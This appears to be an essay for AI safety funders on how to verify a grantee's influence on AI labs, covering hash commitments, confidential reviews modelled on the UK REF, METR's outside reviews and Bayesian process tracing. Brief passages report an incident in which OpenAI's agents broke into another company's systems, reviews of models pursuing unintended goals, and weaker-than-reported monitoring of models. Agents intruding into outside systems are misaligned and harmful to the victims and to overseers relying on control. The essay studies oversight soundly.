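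Google also mostly measured something different from FAR.AI. In its main test of Gemini 3 Pro, Google recruited 610 people and measured whether talking to the model changed their beliefs and behaviour more than reading flashcards did. FAR.AI measured whether a model would try to persuade someone at all, using topics too dangerous to try on real people. Google counted manipulative tactics as well, but King explains that its research doesn't cover forbidden topics such as terrorism and child safety, which the company tests separately. Google may have changed those tests because of FAR.AI, but it hasn't published enough about them for an outsider to know.

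FAR.AI may still have influenced Google. Google has reasons to prefer its own researchers' account, and an outside warning might have led it to start its evaluations sooner. FAR.AI's disclosure could plausibly have contributed to the fall in 2025, but the claim about the evaluations rests on little more than the order of events. Founders Pledge may have private evidence for both. Its grant also pays for tests that FAR.AI is developing for the European Union's AI Office, which could be worth funding even if Google had ignored FAR.AI.

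### What to ask a lab to write

A short statement from Google could have resolved much of this. The table lists what a funder should ask for, with an invented example.

| What to ask for | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | "We added requests to persuade people of violent ideas to our safety training." | Whether the lab acted |
| Its date | "We decided this on June 2." | Whether the advice came first |
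| The advice received | "On May 20 the grantee sent us test results showing that our model agreed to these requests." | What the grantee contributed |
| The alternative considered | "We had planned to do this for the next model, in the autumn." | What the lab would have done without the grantee |
| The signatory's role | "I lead the team that made the decision." | Whether the signatory would know |
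| Who requested the statement | "The grantee asked me to write this and sent a draft, which I changed." | Whether the lab may just be being polite |

Labs are most likely to leave out what they would have done without the research, because an honest answer may reduce the credit they are offering. In the example, the grantee brought the change forward by a few months. If the statement omitted this, a funder might assume that the lab would never have made the change otherwise.

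Who asked for the statement matters because grantees will approach the people most likely to praise them. If a grantee writes to five people at a lab and only one agrees to help, the funder will see only that person's favorable letter. The funder should ask how many people the grantee approached, or write to the lab itself. If the grantee drafted the letter, the details may come from the grantee's memory rather than the signer's. British universities face similar questions when they collect statements for the national research assessment, which has formal rules on corroboration.

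Ideally, someone who was at the meeting where the team made the decision would sign the statement, with the company's permission. A press officer can confirm that the company approved the statement, but probably wasn't at that meeting. The signatory should also disclose any ties to the grantee, such as donations or a former job there.

Some labs will refuse to describe the decision. The funder can then accept a vaguer description, such as "a change to our safety training", as long as the lab still gives the date and the alternative. For example, Google could say whether it already planned to reduce these persuasion attempts when FAR.AI contacted it, without revealing how it trains Gemini.

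### Proving that the advice came first

A grantee can gather some evidence without the lab's help. After each meeting, it can write down the date, who attended, what it advised and how the lab responded. These notes are more reliable than what people remember two years later, but the grantee could rewrite them or change the dates on the files. Sending the funder a copy the same day prevents that, if the confidentiality agreement allows it.

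If the agreement doesn't allow it, the grantee can use a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to create a second document with the same hash, or to recover a document from its hash except by guessing what it contains.

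Suppose a grantee wants to prove later that it wrote a memo before a lab acted:

1. The grantee writes the memo, m, and generates a long random string, r.
2. It joins them together and calculates the hash, c = H(r + m), where H is the hash function and + means placing one after the other.
3. It publishes c somewhere that records the date and that it can't edit later, such as a newspaper or a public timestamping service.
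4. After the lab acts, it shows m and r to someone whom the lab allows to see the memo.
5. That person calculates the hash again. If the result matches c, the memo existed, word for word, by the date of publication.

Without the random string, someone who suspected that the memo contained a single predictable sentence could hash different versions of that sentence until one matched the published hash. Even with the string, the hash reveals that the grantee wrote something on that date, so the grantee should check that its agreement with the lab permits disclosing that.

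A matching hash doesn't prove that anyone at the lab received the memo. The grantee can fix this by emailing the memo to the lab with its hash and asking for a reply that quotes the hash. The reply shows, without revealing the memo's contents, that the memo had arrived by then. It doesn't show that anyone read the memo or acted on it.

Grantees could also cheat by making many predictions and revealing only the successful ones. Suppose a grantee publishes hashes of 20 memos, each recommending a different change, and the lab had a 10% chance of making each change anyway. If those chances are independent, the probability that the lab makes at least one of the changes is:

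1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, or 88%

The grantee could then reveal the matching memo and keep quiet about the other 19. To prevent this, the funder can ask grantees to number their hashes in a single public list and account for every one when they claim success.

Even if a grantee is honest and their memo reached the lab first, the lab may already have planned to do what they suggested. The lab can help by hashing its plans before it hears the advice. If it later shows a reviewer the plan and the change isn't in it, the grantee's claim becomes much stronger. If the change is there, the lab can prove that it had the idea first, which might make it less nervous about listening to outsiders. But without the advice, the lab might still have thought of a change that wasn't in its plan, or failed to carry out one that was.

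## Confidential review by outside assessors

A lab that won't publish its plans may still show them to one outsider. In a confidential review, an assessor whom the lab and the funder both trust reads the private evidence and gives the funder only a conclusion. This lets the funder learn whether the evidence supports a grantee's claim without seeing the lab's secrets.

Nobody seems to have reviewed influence on an AI lab in this way, but a funder could borrow from two existing practices. British panels have judged universities' claims of influence since 2014, with special arrangements for secret work. AI labs have recently let outsiders read internal records to assess how dangerous their models are.

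### How British universities document their impact

The UK's higher education funding bodies use the Research Excellence Framework (REF) to assess university research, and the results help determine how much public money each university gets. In 2014 and 2021, universities had to submit impact case studies, which describe how their research changed something outside academia. *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (Stevenson, Grant and colleagues, 2023) reports that there were more than 6,000 in 2021, each about five pages long. Experts on 34 subject panels graded the case studies.

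The draft REF guidance for 2021 defines impact broadly enough to cover most of what a safety researcher might do for a lab. Impact includes changes to an organization's understanding, practice or policy, as well as harm that the research prevented. The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution" to each claimed impact, meaning that without it the impact would not have happened or would have been much smaller. A case study that fails this test gets the lowest grade.

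Advice counts only if the advice itself, or the researcher's appointment as an adviser, was based on the university's research. An AI safety funder could drop that rule, since it wants to know whether the advice helped, wherever it came from.

In 2021 a claim went through roughly these steps, according to the draft guidance and Fast Track Impact, a website that advises researchers on documenting their impact:

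1. The university chose its strongest examples. A department with fewer than 20 research staff submitted two, and larger ones submitted more.
2. It described the research, the impact and the connection between them, and listed up to ten sources that could corroborate the claim.
3. It could name up to five people for the REF team to contact. The case study gave only their organizations and, where appropriate, their positions.
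4. It sent its supporting evidence to the REF team, which showed it to panel members only on request.
5. The panel graded how far the impact reached and how significant it was.

### Secret and classified impact

Some research impacts are secret, for example when a company uses a university's method in a product it hasn't announced, or a defence ministry uses it in a weapon. REF 2014's *Confidential impact case studies* sets out two procedures for such cases, and the 2021 exercise kept both almost unchanged.

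Case studies containing commercial secrets went to the normal panel if the company agreed. Every panel member had a duty of confidentiality. The university could name members with a conflict of interest, who then never received the case study. A panel's chair could also keep sensitive passages from particular members for their own protection, presumably because anyone who read a company's secrets might later have to show that they hadn't used them. The university could ask the REF team not to publish the case study, or give it a redacted version to publish. The team destroyed the full text once the assessors no longer needed it.

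Classified work followed a stricter procedure:

1. The university asked for permission well in advance, by December 2012 for the 2014 exercise and by December 2019 for the 2021 one. It gave only an outline of the impact, how sensitive it was and what security clearance an assessor would need.
2. The head of the REF team consulted the panel chairs. They had to agree that the normal rules weren't enough, and that they could find assessors with the right clearance, the right expertise and no direct conflict of interest.
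3. The university showed the full case study to those assessors securely.
4. The rest of the panel saw only the outline, and the REF team published no details.

An assessor who joined a panel to review confidential work also had to grade ordinary case studies and take part in the panel's calibration exercise, which helps members apply the same standards. Otherwise, a specialist who read only confidential work might grade it more generously than other members graded public work, without anyone noticing.

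Under REF 2021, universities could withhold commercially sensitive or defence-sensitive information only if publishing it was likely to harm a person or an organization. They could withhold a whole case study only if it would lose its general meaning with the sensitive parts removed.

An AI lab would probably also want the assessor to destroy the evidence after the review. This would protect the lab, but a later reviewer would have nothing to check if someone challenged the verdict. A sensible compromise is for the lab to keep the evidence and the assessor to keep only a cryptographic hash of it, so that the lab can't alter the evidence without being detected.

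The published total doesn't show how many universities used the confidential procedures, so it is hard to tell how willing companies and governments were to take part.

### Letters that universities ask for

Much of the corroboration in the REF consists of testimonials, which universities request from the people who benefited. In 2021, all ten sources could be testimonials. Fast Track Impact thought a wider range of evidence was better, but it also described a "sneaky way" around the ten-source limit. A researcher could interview any number of people, publish their praise in a peer-reviewed article, and cite the article as one source. The rules also allowed several testimonials in one document, which was easier.

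The statements may all be true, but the university chooses who writes them and which five people the REF team may call. Letters that a grantee requests from a lab have the same problem. The panel also reads the university's account of what a company did, not the company's own records. Because universities submit their strongest examples, the grades can't show what share of British research had any impact.

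Someone assessing influence on an AI lab would therefore need to choose some of the witnesses and read the lab's documents. A few outsiders already have that kind of access.

### Outside reviewers inside AI labs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a lab might share confidential information with outsiders. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

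METR has done much of this work, on widely varying terms. In early 2026, it studied the risks from AI agents inside four companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR's investigation, with Redwood, of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November.

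| Subject and date of the 2026 report | What the reviewers could see | How the company could limit the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents at four companies, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning and other nonpublic information | Redact its own nonpublic information, or withdraw silently before approving any of it |
| OpenAI's agents, August | About 1,300 records of what agents did and thought, and conversations with staff | Agree the scope beforehand, which left out how well its safeguards worked |
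| Anthropic's misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part (it did neither) |
| The pace of Anthropic's research, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews with staff | Decline particular requests, and redact anything nonpublic |

The reviewers took no money from the companies for the two investigations whose payment terms are public. Greenblatt states that OpenAI paid nothing for the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (credit for using its models), which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR relies on donations.

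A reviewer can be constrained even when it has formal editorial control. METR kept editorial control in the early 2026 exercise and sent the companies a draft a week before publication only to notify them. But it acknowledges that it needs good relationships with companies and that this need affected its decisions. It challenged few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor especially relevant.

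Anthropic changed its terms in October. It gave six METR employees company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

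In November, METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

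These reviews covered risk, not who had influenced the lab, and how safe a lab is doesn't establish how much it has learned from outsiders. But the reviews show that a lab will sometimes let outsiders read its internal records and publish an unwelcome conclusion.

### When the private version differs

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, in agreement with Anthropic. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

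Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring. The reviewers corrected this by reporting that the private evidence was less favorable, without publishing the examples.

A public statement can also be accurate and still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement in August about how much AI had sped up its research with its private account. Anthropic told the public that the effect was "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

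A lab's statements about outside research could mislead. A lab might truthfully say "We considered outside advice on monitoring" whether it changed its plans after reading a grantee's memo or had already settled them. Its private planning documents would show the difference. They can also show more influence than the lab has admitted, if it adopted a grantee's method and never mentioned it.

### How much assurance a review can give

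Months of free access to a lab can support a firmer verdict than a short visit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more nonpublic information, depend less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The top two aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

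The first or second level would probably be enough for an influence review, because a lab has less reason to deceive an assessor about a grantee's memo than about a dangerous model. An incomplete search is a more likely problem than deception. A lab employee who looks through the planning documents for an hour and finds no mention of the grantee may honestly report that there is none.

Readers also need a way to judge the assessor. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if evaluators publish only a general judgement, outsiders can hardly tell whether they investigated well. A company could then choose overly friendly evaluators and get away with it. Cotra, who was involved in the OpenAI investigation but writes in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as they can. Brinsa reports that METR admitted its November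 assessment left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This objection applies even more strongly to influence, because the evidence a funder most needs (what the lab planned and why it changed its mind) is what the lab will most want to keep secret. An assessor can still let a funder judge how careful the investigation was by publishing which kinds of documents they read, how many people they interviewed, who chose those people, and which requests the lab refused.

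### What the assessor would need

An influence review should start from a written claim that nobody can change later. "Our work affected monitoring at the lab" is too vague because, as with Redwood and Google DeepMind, research can change how someone at a lab thinks about monitoring without being the reason the lab monitors its systems.

The assessor would then try to answer five questions:

- When did the advice reach the lab, and who received it?
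- Did it reach the people who made the decision before they decided?
- What did the lab change, if anything?
- What had it planned to do beforehand?
- Who else, inside or outside the lab, had suggested the same thing?

Each answer should rest on documents where possible. The grantee can supply its memo and meeting notes. The lab would need to supply the plan in force before the advice arrived, the record of the decision, and any messages that mention the grantee or use its distinctive terms. The assessor should run the search for these records, or watch someone run it, and also look for advice that the lab received from other people.

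Assessors need more than summaries. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, which a reader of the summary alone could not have caught. Assessors also need to be able to ask for more information. For another review of Anthropic, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

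The assessor might interview four people for each claim: the grantee, the person who received the advice, the person who made the decision, and someone who opposed it or worked on an alternative. The assessor should choose the last person from a staff list, without help from the lab or the grantee. The assessor can ask questions in the same order as any other interviewer, but can also check the answers against the documents immediately. If a manager remembers planning the change all along but the plan doesn't include it, the assessor can ask the manager why.

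### Redactions and withdrawals

The lab should be able to remove secrets from the report but not change the verdict. The REF's harm test is a good starting point because it requires the lab to say what damage publishing each passage would do. The lab should also have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

Someone also needs to check the redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on what Anthropic had removed. An assessor of influence could do the same and add a sentence such as "The lab removed two passages, and neither affected our verdict."

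As in a survey, silent withdrawals would bias the published results. Suppose ten grantees submit claims and the assessor finds evidence for four. If the other six withdraw after seeing a draft, the published record would show four reviews and four successes. The funder should therefore publish the number of claims before the review starts and count every later withdrawal, whether by a lab or a grantee.

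A verdict that names a specialist adviser can give away a secret by hinting at what the lab is working on. The funder could receive each verdict in confidence and publish only totals across several labs. If the totals cover only a few claims, a knowledgeable reader might still work out which lab was involved.

### A scale for the verdicts

A simple yes or no would hide the differences between hearing advice, believing it and acting on it. The table gives a possible scale.

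| Verdict | What the assessor concluded |
|---|---|
| No sign of influence | A thorough search found no evidence that the advice reached anyone involved before the lab decided |
| Reached the lab | Someone involved received the advice in time, but it didn't noticeably affect their thinking |
| Changed minds | The advice changed what someone involved believed, but the lab didn't act on it |
| Contributed | The lab acted partly because of the advice, but would probably have done much the same at about the same time |
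| Made a difference | Without the advice, the lab would probably have acted later, done less or not acted |
| Could not determine | The records were missing or contradictory, or the lab refused access to them |

Assessors should report "can't tell" separately from "made no difference". An assessor who can't see the lab's plans doesn't know whether the advice mattered, and the grantee shouldn't lose money because the lab withheld those plans. Assessors should also state how confident they are, because a verdict of "made a difference" would justify different decisions at 60% confidence than at 95%.

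A claim can be true even if the evidence offered for it is weak. In its review of the earlier Anthropic report, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence because it found the company's evidence inadequate. An assessor may likewise find that the lab's records confirm a grantee's claim even though the grantee's own account proves little.

Assessors may use the same words differently. Before the review starts, they could all grade the same few invented cases and discuss where they disagree, as REF panels do in their calibration exercise.

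### What it would cost

METR's November assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks over eleven weeks, plus the time of the Anthropic staff who helped. METR (2025) told donors in a progress report that each of its main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. An influence review could be much smaller, since it would examine one decision at a time instead of a whole company's research.

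Much of the cost of a review is the same whether the assessor checks one claim or ten, because the assessor has to negotiate access and pass the lab's security checks only once. Suppose this fixed cost is $100,000 and each claim adds $15,000.

| Claims reviewed at one lab | Total cost | Cost for each claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115,000 | $115,000 |
| 5 | $175,000 | $35,000 |
| 10 | $250,000 | $25,000 |

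A funder deciding whether to renew one $200,000 grant shouldn't spend $115,000 on a review. But if ten claims bear on $5 million of future grants, reviewing them all would cost 5% of that. Funders with grantees at the same lab could share the cost.

A funder could also review a random sample. If it draws eight claims from 40, each grantee knows that it has a one in five chance of facing a review, which should discourage exaggeration. Unlike the REF's hand-picked examples, a random sample also shows roughly how many of the claims are true. If four of the eight hold up, the estimate for all 40 is 50%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points:

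√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 8) × √(32 ÷ 39) = 0.16

The second square root accounts for the funder having already checked a fifth of the claims. Eight reviews would leave a wide range, but they would still distinguish a portfolio in which most claims are true from one in which hardly any are.

### Why a lab might refuse

A lab benefits from a risk review because a good result reassures customers, investors and governments, but an influence review mostly helps the funder and the grantee. It would also take up senior staff's time and might create a document showing that the lab had rejected a warning that later proved correct. Lawyers would worry about that document even if the assessor promised to destroy it.

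The counterfactual question requires the most disclosure from a lab. An assessor needs only one email to confirm that a memo arrived, but finding out what the lab would have done without it requires seeing the lab's plans, which competitors would most like to see. A lab might share the email but withhold the plans, and then the assessor could say only that the advice had reached the lab.

Precautions that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits would help here. One or two assessors could read the plans at the lab under a strict confidentiality agreement and take no copies. If some material is too sensitive for them to read, an AI system could search the files and report only whether the change appears in plans made before a certain date. Someone would first need to test the system on documents with known answers, since a missed page could reverse the conclusion.

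The best time to ask a lab to agree to a review is before the grantee starts advising it. A lab that wants the grantee's help has a reason to accept a clause allowing a short review a year later, and its staff will know to keep a copy of the plan they had before the advice. By the time the funder is deciding whether to renew the grant, the lab already has the advice and gains little by agreeing.

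A funder could also ask to add two or three questions to a review already under way. Assessors who work inside a lab every day could answer them with little extra work, but they can't look into influence on their own initiative. The agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions about safety itself, so a lab would probably consider questions about grantees outside the review's scope unless its contract with the assessors mentioned them.

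### Assessors who are also grantees

METR looks like the obvious candidate for assessor because it has the expertise and already has people inside Anthropic, but it also produces tests that labs use. If a funder wanted to know how much its RE-Bench test had affected Google's decisions, METR would be judging its own work. It might also have to assess claims by other nonprofits that are friends or are competing with it for donations.

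Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Anthropic can also take away METR's access. Gyges is writing about risk, where a mistake could be catastrophic. For a decision about a grant, the same ties might be tolerable if the assessor disclosed them and someone without such ties could review the verdict.

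Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, go further, recommending compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

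In an influence review, having the funder pay the assessor is as much of a problem as having the lab pay. The staff who chose a grant would like to hear that it worked, and an assessor who hopes for more commissions will know that. Several funders could pay into a common pool that assigns assessors to claims and pays them a fixed fee before they reach a verdict. Grantees and labs could identify assessors who have a conflict of interest, as British universities can, but shouldn't be able to choose their own assessor.

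The REF can draw its assessors from the whole of British academia and beyond, but AI safety has far fewer experts, and many of them have worked for, advised or applied for money from one another. A funder could bring in an experienced auditor or a machine-learning academic who doesn't seek AI safety grants. They would have fewer loyalties, but might not notice that a lab's "new" test was a grantee's old one under another name. A safety researcher could point that out. It is probably safest for the researcher to answer technical questions and the outsider to decide the verdict, with both names on the report.

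## Weighing the evidence together

A funder may have a grantee's claim, a remark from a lab researcher and a friendly letter, but no citation. None of this settles whether the grantee influenced the lab, and the evidence may conflict. The funder still has to decide how likely the claim is to be true.

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. An investigator works out what evidence to expect if the claim is true and what to expect if it is false, then looks for evidence that would distinguish the two possibilities. Political scientists use it for questions like why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. It suits a funder because a lab makes each decision only once, and nobody can rerun that decision without the grantee.

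The investigator should make these predictions before looking for evidence. The World Bank advises evaluators to ask what observable traces each step of a claim might have left. For private advice, the steps might be that the memo arrived, someone with authority read it, that person changed their mind, and the lab acted.

### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test, which differ in what an investigator learns from finding the evidence and from not finding it. Suppose a grantee says a lab added a second safety test to its release procedure because of the grantee's memo.

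| Test | If the investigator finds the evidence | If the investigator doesn't find it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The claim survives, but remains unproven | The claim is probably false | The memo reached the lab before the decision |
| Smoking gun | The claim is very probably true | Little changes | A manager wrote to a colleague, "The memo convinced me" |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is very probably true | The claim is probably false | The lab's log, which gives the reason for every change, names the memo |
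| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely | A researcher told the grantee that the memo was useful |

Most of what a funder hears is straw-in-the-wind evidence. Hoop tests are often the easiest way to make progress, since a single date can rule out a claim, but the funder has to use the right date. *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) describes an evaluation of whether a toolkit for studying cities in crisis had influenced Amman's resilience strategy. The toolkit came out a month after the strategy, so the claim of influence seemed to fail the hoop test. The evaluators then learned that an aid organization had used a draft of the toolkit in research that fed into the strategy. A grantee's paper may likewise reach a lab as a draft long before anyone can cite it.

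### From tests to probabilities

Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, combined process tracing with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. They wanted evaluators to have explicit criteria for judging claims of contribution, and used a campaign for universal health care in Ghana as their example. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

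new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, the funder divides the odds by one plus the odds.

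Evidence can be unlikely under both explanations and still strongly favor one of them. In Amman, the evaluators found about 650 words of the aid organization's recommendations copied into the city's strategy. Befani put the chance of so much copying at 1 in 100 if the recommendations had influenced the strategy and 1 in 100,000 if they hadn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

The Amman evaluators had much weaker evidence that the aid organization had used the toolkit's interview questions in its research. Their best evidence was that its researchers had last opened the files around the time their fieldwork began, which gave a probability of 79%. A claim that depends on every link in a causal chain can't be more probable than the least probable link. A funder may likewise be nearly certain that a memo reached a lab and that the lab changed its procedure, but much less sure that anyone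 changed their mind because of the memo.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue for dropping the four categories because evidence differs in degree, not type. They also advise investigators to compare a claim with specific alternatives. "The advice had no influence" could mean that nobody read the memo, that another adviser had already made the same point, or that the lab had planned the change all along. A lab researcher is much more likely to mention the grantee in the last two cases than in the first.

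When the evidence is something a person said, Fairfield and Charman recommend asking how likely that person would be to say it under each explanation. They treat a source's honesty as part of this question instead of scoring it separately, since an informant may have a reason to lie only if the claim is false.

They want the competing explanations to be mutually exclusive. Befani doesn't require this, because an outcome often has several causes. A funder can satisfy both by carefully wording the explanations it compares, such as "without the advice, the lab would have acted later, done less or not acted" and "the lab would have done the same thing at the same time". Only one of these can be true, but the first still allows for other causes.

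### A gorilla fee in Uganda

Befani also applied the method to a decision by the Uganda Wildlife Authority. The authority decided to raise the amount local communities receive from each fee tourists pay to see mountain gorillas in Bwindi Impenetrable National Park from $5 to $10. A conservation network had found that local people kept using the park illegally partly because they thought their share of its benefits was unfair. The network's chairman wrote to the authority asking for exactly this increase.

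The evaluators began with a claim that the network had influenced conservation decisions in Uganda. The claim was too vague to test, so they narrowed it to whether the network had contributed to this particular decision.

| Evidence | Chance if the network contributed | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails or minutes acknowledging the network's research | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.75 |
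| The chairman's letter | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| Board minutes showing a network member proposing the increase | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| No sign of similar research by anyone else | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 165. Befani started from even odds, so the probability rose from 50% to 99.4%. The evaluators also tested a rival claim, that the authority had relied on someone else's research, and its probability fell to about 1%.

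The 99.4% figure assumes that the four pieces of evidence are independent, which Befani argues only cautiously. Once the chairman had written the letter, a member of the same network might well have raised the proposal at a board meeting even if the board had already made up its mind. If the minutes are given a ratio of 2 instead of 12, and the starting probability is 20%, the result is 87%. The evaluators, Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, weren't all outsiders. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) led the network, and three of the four evaluators worked there.

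The strongest evidence came from board minutes, which an AI lab would rarely show to a funder. Without them, the estimate rises from the same starting point of 20% to 77%.

### An invented case

Suppose a grantee privately advised a lab to test its models again after the last round of training, and the lab began doing so in June. The grantee claims that without its advice, the lab would have added the second test later or not at all. Most advice changes nothing, so the funder starts by giving this claim a 20% chance of being true. All figures are invented.

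| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The grantee makes the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| A lab researcher mentions the grantee unprompted | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 3 | 75% |
| Her close colleague mentions it too | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 82% |
| The lab writes a letter that the grantee requested | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 88% |

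The grantee's own claim is weak evidence of influence, because most grantees without influence would also make it. If assessors had already checked a random sample of similar claims and found 27% of them true, the funder could skip the first two rows and start from 27%.

The unprompted mention is the strongest evidence, because the researcher would hardly ever bring up the grantee if the advice hadn't mattered. Even if it had, there is only a 40% chance that she would mention the grantee, since she may have forgotten where the idea came from or may not be free to say.

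If her colleague's mention were independent, its likelihood ratio would also be 8, and it would raise the probability from 75% to 96%. But the two researchers eat lunch together, and the colleague has probably heard the story from her. Given that she has already told it, the colleague has a 60% chance of repeating it even if it is false. That lowers the ratio to 1.5, so the colleague's mention raises the probability only to 82%.

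Befani's shortcut for partly overlapping evidence is to move the two chances towards each other until the gap between them has halved. For the colleague, 0.4 and 0.05 become about 0.31 and 0.14, which gives 87%. Halving the gap again gives 82%. The number of halvings is a matter of judgement, like the correlation in the formula for informants who share the same errors.

The letter adds little because the grantee asked for it. An admission that the lab had overlooked the problem would have been much stronger evidence.

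### What a missing trace means

The funder now searches for a documentary trace, such as a citation or an acknowledgement in the lab's safety policy, and finds none. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* repeats an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, who point out that feeling for change in your pocket and finding none is strong evidence that you have none. The search is convincing because you would almost certainly have felt any coins. A funder searching a lab's publications usually can't be as confident that the search would reveal any influence.

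| Type of lab | Chance of no trace if the claim is true | Chance of no trace if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 86% |
| Open | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 60% |

At the closed lab, influence usually leaves no trace, so finding none hardly changes the probability that the grantee's claim is true. At a lab that credits outsiders 80% of the time when their advice matters, finding no trace counts heavily against the claim. The chance of finding nothing when the claim is false is 0.95 rather than 1 because labs occasionally cite work they didn't use.

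The funder should also be careful about treating several missing traces as independent evidence. A closed lab's papers, blog, model reports, safety policy and job advertisements might all omit the grantee because of a single rule against naming advisers. The five omissions together may then deserve little more weight than one, and multiplying five factors of 0.84 to get 0.42 could overstate the evidence.

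Finding no sign of influence also counts for more when the funder has looked long and thoroughly. A missing citation means less three months after the advice than three years after it, especially if the lab delays its papers.

### How much depends on judgement

Other people could reasonably choose different numbers. The table shows the final probability in the invented case, before the search for a trace, for three starting probabilities and different chances that the lab researcher would mention the grantee even if the claim were false.

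| Starting probability | 2% chance of a mention if false | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 76% | 44% |
| 20% | 95% | 88% | 64% |
| 40% | 98% | 95% | 83% |

With the same evidence, the probability that the claim is true ranges from 44% to 98% across the nine cases. A funder that reports 88% without this range overstates what it knows. But a funder that plans to renew the grant whenever the claim is more likely true than false would renew in eight of the nine cases.

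The funder can also use the table to decide what to investigate next. The result falls sharply if lab staff often mention the grantee because it is famous, and the funder can check for this by interviewing staff at a lab the grantee never advised.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can detect | Main error | Cost | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications and citations | Use of published work | Missing private advice | Low | Managers who approve the lab's papers |
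| Career moves | A route for tacit knowledge | Crediting hires who changed nothing | Low | Hardly anyone, though staff can keep their teams private |
| Interviews | How the lab made a decision | Forgetfulness and politeness | Moderate | Staff who refuse, or whose contracts forbid an answer |
| Anonymous surveys | How common it is to use outside research | More replies from people who use it | Moderate | The lab, or staff who ignore the survey |
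| Informants | Events that staff would only tell a friend | Several people repeating one story | Years of a grantmaker's time | The informant, or the informant's contract |
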